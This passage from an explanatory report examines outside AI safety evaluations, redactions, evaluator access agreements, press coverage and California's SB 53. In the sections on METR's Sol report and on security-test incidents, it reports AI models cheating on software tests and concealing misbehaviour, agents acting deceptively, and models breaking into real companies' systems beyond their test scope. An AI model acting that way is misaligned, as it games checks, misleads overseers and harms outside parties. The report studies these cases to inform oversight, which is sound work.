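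METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress within 12 months. If that's right, faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up the research again. But METR admitted that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it might be missing some.

### What Anthropic removed

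Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions" from the public version.

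Much of the report remained, including the benchmark comparison with its confidence interval and the main findings from the interviews. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. One gap is the analysis of bottlenecks, which thezvi regretted losing. Readers have METR's opinion that nothing will soon slow Anthropic down, and its warning that the opinion kept changing, but not the analysis behind that opinion.

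thezvi reads the public arguments as merely the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and thinks METR is implying that the hidden part is stronger. That may be so. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. Another expert could have read the same evidence and come to a different view.

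Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy on scaling up its models, gave a longer explanation on the day of publication, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reproduces in full. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, "and I accept that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work." He still thought Anthropic had made the right choice.

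The safety reason is plausible. If a particular use of AI has nearly doubled the pace of research, a competitor that learns of it could copy it within months. But the commercial reason would justify the same cuts, so an outsider can't tell how much each reason influenced them.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such offering ever. It had an obvious interest in how the report would look, but it's hard to know whether it would have welcomed the findings. A doubling of the pace is a safety warning, but it could also suggest to investors that the company is moving ahead of its competitors. The report is therefore a poor test of whether Anthropic would allow an unwelcome conclusion to be published. I see no evidence that the offering affected the date or the redactions. McCandlish wrote that the process had begun earlier in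 the year, and METR published only a week after finishing its work.

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR published a second report on November 5, reviewing a risk report by Anthropic. The risk report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR read both the public version and a private one.

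In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the same day that the work wasn't yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

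METR did its own sum for one of Anthropic's leading indicators, working from numbers in the private version, and got a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa writes that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to ETV Bharat, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's public sentence accurately summarized its central estimate. It might still have been true in October, since the rough calculation above gives an AI effect of about 1.7. But nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic didn't tell the public about its own doubt that the figure was below 2. Someone who read only "not yet" could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5.

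Confidentiality is a weak excuse for leaving it out. A competitor would learn nothing about training a model from the words "it seems plausible we do exceed". In November Anthropic also allowed METR to publish an estimate of about two, which suggests the figure itself wasn't confidential. Anthropic may simply have wanted a short answer for a public document, but it chose the more reassuring one.

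The wording could matter under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models and includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after reading the report and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already. She did not describe herself as a member of the assessment team.

METR had objected to Anthropic's reasoning on the same subject before. In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff about using its models, which METR thought was little help because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR's own research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked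 the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. By METR's account, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in this way by the autumn.

Readers waited 83 days for an outside assessment of the August report. They would have waited much longer to learn about the private version's wording if METR hadn't had access to both versions.

### The terms side by side

The November study ran under its own agreement. Anthropic had announced new general terms for outside evaluators before METR published the study, and OpenAI announced its agreements later that month. The table compares them with the terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was published in May and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A dash means a term is still unclear.

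| Arrangement | Access | Duration | What the developer may redact | May the evaluator disclose redactions? | Can the developer block findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company report, May 2026 | Non-public evidence from each company | Four-week assessment window | Non-public evidence | Yes | It could refuse approval for non-public evidence |
| METR's acceleration study at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | 11 weeks | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on it | Not the highest-level conclusions |
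| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | – | – | – | Yes, publication needs approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | – | Some information | Yes, and challenge redactions publicly | No |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | – | Narrow categories | Yes, and challenge redactions publicly | No |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | 4 months | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, and explain their effect | In part, for findings from staff conversations |
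| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' internal workings | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models and alignment tests | 6 weeks, with about 8 more planned for 2027 | – | – | Yes, for results on internal-only models |

The first two rows show why the right to disclose redactions matters to readers. Without it, METR's May and November reports would have looked equally complete. In May, METR could state that, apart from what it noted in the text, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. It also had good access for at least part of that work; 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a tester who spent three weeks embedded inside Anthropic. In November, METR used the same kind of statement to warn that most of its best evidence was missing.

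### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its new terms on October 15. That week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

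Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. The evaluators can't see customer data or legally privileged material. They normally can't see the architecture of the models either, because they may also work with other companies, but Anthropic may share it when there's a strong enough reason.

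METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. This limits leaks, but METR also can't easily pool what it knows about the company.

Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed in advance. This is a clear improvement on the terms of the acceleration study, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. McCandlish stressed that the study was separate from the embedded programme, so the heavy redactions in November don't break the promise made in October.

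They do raise doubt about how narrow the categories will be in practice. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. If these are the only categories, Anthropic would have had to leave in much of what it cut from the acceleration study. But according to Clubic, Anthropic also regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and METR needed exactly those kinds of data to explain the speed-up.

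The other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio is in the first tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Clubic reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, which includes not depending on it financially. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to develop new safeguards together. Faculty may do useful technical testing, but a partnership of that size makes it hard to call it independent in the way METR is.

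Anthropic compared the embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admitted that the parallel isn't perfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while banks can't choose their examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised another problem in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. METR and Redwood's experience at OpenAI in August supports his point, since they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Six people can still find serious problems in the areas they have time to examine, but they can't vouch for the areas they don't reach.

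### OpenAI's four agreements

On September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two organisations new to this kind of work: Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and Transluce, which examines how well a developer's own tests work.

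Apollo has the clearest published terms. It will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It will assess four claims, including whether OpenAI's training gave models a reason to subvert human control and whether the company would detect such an attempt. According to Apollo's summary of the conditions, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are considerably better for readers than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required OpenAI's prior written approval for any publication.

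A less welcome condition is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. The rule protects the company from an employee's mistake or an offhand remark that an evaluator misunderstood. It would also have applied to some of the most useful information in the Hugging Face investigation, such as researchers' accounts of earlier unauthorised message boards. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

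METR's role at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and test checkpoints. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two have agreed in outline on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

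Transluce has six weeks to study the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't tell the public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This looked much like contract work to thezvi.

OpenAI says evaluators get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. It says it designed the arrangements with advice from the evaluators, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard for such work yet. It describes the agreements as a first phase and as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary pact that it and other companies signed in September.

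Critics replied that Altman had promised something else. According to thezvi, the evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and can talk only to certain people. None of the four is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that before he left he saw evaluators bargaining over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the evaluators had to bargain when Altman had already made the commitment publicly. The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published scope of the agreements supports their main point.

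I think the criticism is right about access. An employee can follow a lead from one project to the next, and none of these evaluators can do that freely. But OpenAI and Anthropic differ less than they first appear to. Anthropic has given employee-level access to only one organisation, and its terms for SecureBio are stricter about publication than OpenAI's terms for Apollo. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who criticised METR's narrow role, still called the four collaborations reasonable and wanted OpenAI to treat them as a first step.

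### Should the evidence be public?

Six weeks before the acceleration study came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against publishing verdicts without evidence. She was writing for herself, not for METR. She said it is too early to talk about "auditing" AI companies, because an auditor needs clear claims and agreed methods, and there's no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might escape human control. In her view, outside investigators can be useful by producing evidence, much as scientists do, and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but not that it had judged every hard question correctly.

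She expected three benefits. Companies could learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is legally and socially difficult to do in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees, could join the debate. And everyone could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

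The acceleration study is a hard case for the first benefit. Cotra wants competitors to read and copy the details, but Anthropic cut them to prevent that. Both positions make sense because they concern different kinds of evidence. A method for monitoring AI agents makes other companies safer if they adopt it, while a method for training models faster may only intensify the race between them. The argument for openness is therefore much stronger for the Hugging Face investigation or a test of safeguards than for the causes of Anthropic's speed-up.

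Her other two reasons apply fully to the study. METR's estimate depended heavily on its choices, its own staff disagreed, and its view of the bottlenecks changed more than once. A second opinion is most valuable in such a case, but outsiders can't give one. METR published the data behind its time horizons, so others could recalculate them and argue about the method. But they can only decide how much to trust METR's estimate of the share of the speed-up due to AI.

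Cotra concedes that evaluators can't publish everything. The Hugging Face report left out the investigators' prompts and code, and companies will always need to protect some intellectual property. Even without supporting details, METR's estimate is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, because METR had no shares to sell and had seen the internal data.

Anthropic could let others check METR's verdict without revealing its methods to competitors. It could show the full 100 pages to a second evaluator, or to a government institute, and let that body state publicly whether it agreed with METR. thezvi would go further and have Congress ask for the full report, and subpoena Anthropic if necessary. Anthropic could also promise to release the redacted evidence after a year or two, when competitors will have found many of the same methods. McCandlish left this option open when he wrote that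 the company was still weighing the pros and cons of what it had removed.

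## How journalists and the public receive the findings

Most people will hear about an evaluator's report from a news story, however much of the report the evaluator is able to publish. The journalist writing the story may have had the findings for a week or an hour, and may have got them from the evaluator, the developer or someone who wasn't supposed to share them.

### How a finding gets into the news

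The simplest way for findings to reach journalists and the public is a post that everyone can read at the same time. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and METR posted its evaluation of the model. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) covered both that day in the trade magazine R&D World. The article also quoted OpenAI's system card, so some version of the card was already public at the limited preview, before the general release in July.

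Sometimes one outlet gets the news first. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* was an exclusive about the same model, published before OpenAI released it. The Financial Times based its 2025 story about OpenAI's shorter safety tests on leaks from eight people. Such stories can reveal what a company would rather keep quiet, but other outlets have to repeat claims they can't check. After The Information reported on the cross-testing talks between OpenAI and Anthropic, other outlets disagreed about whether the talks were continuing.

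Evaluators also speak to legislators. METR lists written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate on September 30, 2026, about the Hugging Face incident and similar risks elsewhere in the industry.

Under an embargo, journalists receive material early and agree not to publish it before a set time. Science reporters have worked this way for about a century, so their experience is the best guide to how embargoes affect news coverage.

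### What embargoes give reporters and what they cost

Science editors at newspapers and news agencies began demanding advance copies of research papers in the 1920s because they needed time to understand difficult ideas, according to Physics World's *Mind the hack*.

*Science in the News* (Parthasarathy, 2006) explains that journals now usually send out press releases about a week before publication. The article appeared in PLoS Biology, which uses embargoes itself. The embargo lets reporters interview the researchers and their peers without worrying that a competitor will publish first. Vincent Kiernan, who wrote a book on embargoes, told WNYC Studios' *Embargoed Science* that journalists know they won't have the story first but also "won't have the story last".

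In return, the source chooses the publication date, which can hurt the public when the information is urgent. SEJ's *When news embargoes may endanger public health* describes a journalist covering a mumps outbreak who wanted to report whether extra vaccinations had worked. The journal Pediatrics had the answer under embargo, so he could report that people had received the extra doses but not whether the doses had helped.

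The source also influences which findings get attention. Parthasarathy acknowledged that embargoes give a journal free, coordinated publicity around the world. She described a paper on the songs of male mice that readers downloaded more than 40,000 times in one week. Its lead author thought the attention was disproportionate. Kiernan argued in *Embargoed Science* (2006) that a few elite journals use embargoes to control press coverage of science. Nieman Lab's *On an embargo-driven beat, science reporters aim to build for context* (2011) says that embargoes give reporters time to get outside comment but also give journals power over reporters.

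Reporters may not need so much time. An American Physical Society article quotes Peter Wrobel of Nature, a journal that embargoes papers, as saying, "It doesn't require five or six days, or even three, to write most stories". But abolishing embargoes wouldn't necessarily improve journalism. In a 2009 debate reported by Discover, Kiernan conceded that the "real problem is not the embargo" and blamed competition and editors' deadlines.

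A close-hold embargo is much more restrictive. Journalists get the news early only if they agree not to seek outside comment before the embargo lifts, so they can't use the extra time for its main purpose. Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration made such a deal with selected reporters. Outsiders learned of it only because a New York Times editor had added a sentence about it to a story. Physics Today's *Critics condemn restrictions forced on science media* (2016) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who called ordinary embargoes reasonable and beneficial to the public but condemned the FDA's version.

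### Little evidence of embargoes in AI

There is little public evidence of how often AI companies use embargoes or advance briefings for safety findings. None of the articles about Sol discussed below mentions either. Buntz's same-day story had detailed figures, but he wouldn't have needed early access, because METR's post was short and already public. As the FDA case suggests, journalists who accept such terms may not tell their readers, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that there were none.

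An embargo would probably help reporters less with a new AI model than with a scientific paper. A reporter with an advance copy of a paper can send it to any expert in the field, who can judge the methods. Before a model's release, the outsiders who know it best are usually its evaluators, who have signed NDAs. Unless the developer waived those terms, a reporter could consult only experts who had never used the model.

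Parthasarathy also defended her journal's embargoes on the grounds that anyone could read the full paper for free as soon as the embargo lifted. METR's report on Sol met that condition, but a private briefing about a redacted report would not, because readers couldn't check the reporter's account against the evidence.

### What journalists kept from METR's report on Sol

METR's post on Sol is a good test of press coverage because it contained two warnings that readers needed: METR considered none of its three time-horizon estimates robust, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post.

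Four English-language articles covered the report:

- The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*
- eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), which appeared on July 30, almost five weeks after METR's post
- Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*
- Buntz's article from the day of the preview

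| Text | Estimates given, in hours | States that none is robust or reliable | Mentions OpenAI's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 11.3, 71 and over 270 | Yes | Yes |
| Buntz | 11.3, 71 and over 270 | Yes | No |
| eWeek | 11.3, 71 and over 270 | Yes | No |
| The Decoder | 11.3 and over 270 | Yes | No |
| Transformer | 11.3 and over 270 | Yes | No |

All four outlets kept the warning about the numbers. The Decoder changed "robust" to "reliable", which is easier to understand and close enough in meaning. Transformer didn't print the 71-hour estimate but explained that leaving out the cheating attempts had made the result too uncertain to use.

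None of the four stories mentioned that OpenAI had reviewed and approved METR's text. Buntz and Transformer called METR independent, and The Decoder called the evaluation independent. METR wrote that the review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone, so the omission probably didn't mislead anyone about Sol's behaviour. The omission matters more for METR's reassuring judgement that Sol wasn't far beyond other models, because that judgement relied partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI. Only eWeek told readers where those scores came from. NPR raised questions about the independence of evaluators in a separate story that autumn, three months after the coverage of Sol.

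eWeek explained that a time horizon isn't how long a model can work without stopping, and that METR hadn't shown Sol could reliably do 270 hours of human work. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, which helps explain why the high estimates are so unstable. But under the subheading "Messy data, but Mythos still leads", it ranked Sol against Claude Mythos Preview using a measurement it had just told readers not to rely on.

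The Decoder claimed in its headline that Sol cheats on software tests "more than any model before it". METR made a narrower claim, comparing Sol only with public models that it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, Sol tried to cheat slightly less often than GPT-5.5.

The Decoder also wrote that Sol "tried to cover its tracks" during the software tests. METR did report that the model had concealed misbehaviour, but it drew on both its own observations and incidents inside OpenAI, and its examples from the software tests were about finding hidden answers. Digital Magazin's *GPT-5.6 Sol schummelt*, a German article that credits The Decoder for its account of METR's findings, repeated the claim and the same two estimates. Its readers received METR's findings through two news outlets and had no way of seeing how the claim differed from what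 METR reported.

One outlet did mention the confidentiality agreement, but distorted it. 新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a Chinese article from June 27, reported that METR had struggled to disclose its report under an NDA and pressure from OpenAI's lawyers. METR mentioned a required review but no pressure, and said it was very reasonable for developers to check such reports. The article also gave a confidence interval of 5 to 11,400 hours, which METR never published. That interval combines the lower limit for the 11.3-hour estimate with the upper limit for the 71-hour one.

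Transformer made the best use of OpenAI's system card. In its list of what readers should know, OpenAI had written that Sol goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, "though absolute rates remain low". Transformer found the rate for one such measure, 0.00251, and explained that in about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees, Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's description was accurate, but the number lets readers decide for themselves whether the rate is low.

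### How an evaluator can make misreading less likely

In notes on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) discussed a study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. METR was concerned that people would overgeneralise the result and conclude that AI tools weren't useful.

The researchers considered giving their main chart a title based on the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup". They had stronger evidence for this than for the slowdown, whose confidence interval came close to zero. But they had measured a slowdown, and it was in tension with METR's other work, which showed AI improving fast. If METR had played down the slowdown and its general view of AI was wrong, it would have misled people. METR chose "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as it could to the title and subtitle, because it expected many people to see only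 the chart.

METR also wished its blog post about the time horizons paper had been clearer about which tasks the results covered. Many people thought the results applied to all tasks, when they applied only to software tasks that a computer can mark. The paper itself discussed this limit at length.

The coverage of Sol fits that lesson. All four English-language articles reported METR's statement that none of its three estimates was robust, which appeared in the same paragraph as the estimates, but they omitted OpenAI's review, which METR mentioned in a separate note. Apollo Research said in nearly every point of its summary that it had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, and journalists generally kept that qualification. These are only two reports, and editors may have found the review less interesting. Still, an evaluator that wants readers to know about a developer's approval could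 mention it in the same sentence as the main result.

Research on health news also suggests that the source's wording affects coverage. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* found that press releases and news stories tended to emphasise the benefits of experimental treatments, which the researchers thought was probably related to "spin" in the conclusions of the scientific abstracts. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites earlier work showing that inaccuracies in the news frequently begin in press releases, which often leave out a study's limitations. For an AI model, the equivalent of the press release is the developer's launch announcement, which the evaluator seldom writes.

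### When the press makes the disclosure

In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking test run by the security company Irregular. The test was supposed to involve a fictional company and no internet access, but Irregular had unintentionally left the connection open. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google published nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents in September, according to *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026).

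Google confirmed the security testing incidents on Friday, September 18, about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) noted that Google had been one of the few AI companies that hadn't disclosed such an incident.

Google argued that the intrusions didn't warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find security holes. Google said it had made sure the affected companies were told. Irregular said the problem was the same one already made public through incidents at other companies, and that it had since fixed all known issues on its side.

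The comparison with a bug bounty is weak, because a company that runs one invites people to look for security flaws, and nothing suggests that these three had invited Gemini. The public already knew about the fault in Irregular's tests, but until September people could reasonably have thought it hadn't affected Google's models, since other developers had disclosed their incidents and Google hadn't.

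Euronews' *Anthropic admits its most powerful AI model hacked into three organisations' systems* (2026) reported that by July 31 Anthropic had checked more than 141,000 test runs and announced that versions of Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. The announcement came days after OpenAI's first account of its own incident. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays a Guardian story, says that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike Google, chose to disclose. That is a little generous to OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack on its own systems.

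On August 31, METR published an account of two security incidents from earlier in the year, including the theft of a key for using public AI models. It believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information, and by Google's reasoning it could have kept the incidents private.

By staying silent, Google also withheld a finding in its favour. According to Google, Gemini stopped each time it realised that the systems were real. A News reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had continued after suspecting it was inside a real company. If Google's account is right, researchers would want to know why the models behaved differently. A News attributed the claim that Gemini stopped to Google, while Sabin stated it as fact.

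Some of the coverage also obscured who had made the incidents public. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* opened by saying that Google "has disclosed" the breakout and didn't credit the Journal in the part about the incident. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) said in its summary that Google hadn't thought public disclosure necessary. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* got the order of events right, but its headline called the victims AI companies, which none of the other reports supports.

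### What is known about trust

None of these articles or evaluations measured whether reading about the findings changed people's trust in OpenAI or Google. Opinion polls can show how many people trust AI companies or want independent testing, but someone who supports testing in principle may react differently to an actual report. To measure a report's effect, researchers would need to give different versions of the same news to randomly chosen groups.

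In a University of Michigan experiment, 1,843 participants read realistic social media threads by fictional astronomers and geoscientists. Some threads described a success and others a failure, with or without a story about the struggles behind the research. The researchers measured how competent, warm, honest and open the scientists seemed, and how much the participants supported science. According to *Lessons learned*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, sharing failures improved both people's view of the scientists and their support for science.

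This is some evidence that admitting a problem doesn't have to damage trust, but it may not apply to AI companies. The fictional scientists were reporting their own failures, weren't selling a product, and hadn't been caught making a false claim. METR's correction of its time horizons resembles the experiment more than Anthropic's correction of its espionage announcement does, but neither is a close match. It is still conjecture that publishing a correction makes an AI company or an evaluator more trusted.

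Readers might trust a developer more because it let METR test its model, or less because METR found cheating. They might also doubt METR if they learned that the developer had approved the report. Researchers could test this with three versions of a story about Sol: one without METR's findings, one with them, and one that also explained OpenAI's review. They could ask each group of readers how much they trusted OpenAI and METR, and whether they understood that the estimates weren't robust. The last question matters because a story can increase trust by leaving out a warning.

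There is better evidence that coverage affects what experts do. A study discussed in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials* compared scientific citations of medical papers that the New York Times had covered with citations of similar papers it hadn't. The researchers made the same comparison for three months when the newspaper was on strike, which helped them separate the effect of publicity from the possibility that the Times picked better papers. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials* describes the study as clear evidence that press coverage influences researchers. But citing a paper is different from trusting a company, so the study isn't evidence about public confidence in AI.

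### Checks for launch day

Health journalists have tried a fixed set of checks. Henry and Wilson, in *What Are the Roles and Responsibilities of the Media*, described an Australian website that rated medical stories on ten criteria, such as whether a treatment was genuinely new and whether the article mentioned alternatives. Stories averaged 52 per cent in early 2005, slightly better than the year before. Print and online stories differed most in whether they used independent sources, gave figures for benefits and covered possible harms.

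A reporter covering a new AI model could make the following checks on the day of its release:

1. Read the evaluator's own report if there is one, including the notes and footnotes. A summary in the system card may leave out who approved the report, as OpenAI's summary of METR's work on Sol did.
2. Find the evaluator's main warning about its result and put it next to the number. If there's room for only one of them, leave out the number.
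3. Ask the evaluator and the developer which version the evaluator tested, how long it had, and whether the developer could remove or block anything. Print the answers, or report that they declined to answer.
4. Before comparing two models, check that the evaluator used the same tasks and scoring rules for both. "The highest rate METR has found with this scaffold" is a safer claim than "the highest rate ever".
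5. Look for the number behind words such as "low" or "rare", and find out what it is a percentage of.
6. Call an expert who didn't build the model, test it or take money from the developer. The expert may not have used the model yet, but can still say whether the test supports the conclusion.
7. If the behaviour happened in a fictional scenario, put that in the headline as well as the text.
8. Tell readers how the information became public. If a company confirmed something only after a newspaper asked, write "confirmed", and credit the newspaper. If the company supplied the material under an embargo, mention that too.
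9. Save a copy of the system card and the evaluator's report, and check both again a few weeks later. If a figure has changed, correct the original story, because people will keep finding it through search.

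## What rules require, and what companies do with the findings

A reporter can check a developer's claims on launch day only if somebody has published the evidence by then. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, its voluntary promises about safety reports had no deadlines. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that set deadlines, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign. These rules cover the developer's own documents in some detail but leave most questions about an outside evaluator's report to the evaluator's contract with the company.

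### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and the law has applied since January 1, 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" on its website before or when it makes a new frontier model available. The report can be a system card, and it must cover basics such as the model's intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

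SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how it compares with the company's other models. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider the model frontier. Under SB 53, that reason would be valid only if GPT-4.1 fell below the threshold. Calling a model "Experimental", as Google did, wouldn't delay the report, because the duty to publish begins when outsiders can use the model, not counting evaluators who receive it for testing.

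"Catastrophic risk" is a narrow term. It means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model escaping control. A developer can therefore leave out findings about flattery or invented facts, which made up much of what Anthropic and OpenAI reported about each other in 2025.

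SB 53 doesn't require outside testing. A developer that invited no outside evaluators can report that and still comply. The law also gives evaluators no right to publish what they find.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This rule is better than the terms in many evaluators' contracts, but it covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. When OpenAI cuts a passage from a report that METR publishes, SB 53 doesn't require anyone to explain the cut.

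The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can't use a records request to get the reports sent to the office, but the office will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

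Many of the incidents that made news in 2026 might not qualify as critical incidents. Three of the four kinds involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe of the size described above. The fourth involves a model deceiving its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Gemini's entry into three companies' systems probably meets none of these definitions if, as Google maintains, it caused no harm. The attack on Hugging Face is less clear, because some of OpenAI's agents did act deceptively, but lawyers could argue about whether they were deceiving OpenAI or somebody else, and about how much risk the attack revealed.

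Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This duty fills a gap, because some dangers begin before a model is released. But these summaries are confidential too.

SB 53 protects employees who handle these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so an employee in the position Tomek Korbak described couldn't rely on this section to protect conversations with METR.

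### New York and Illinois

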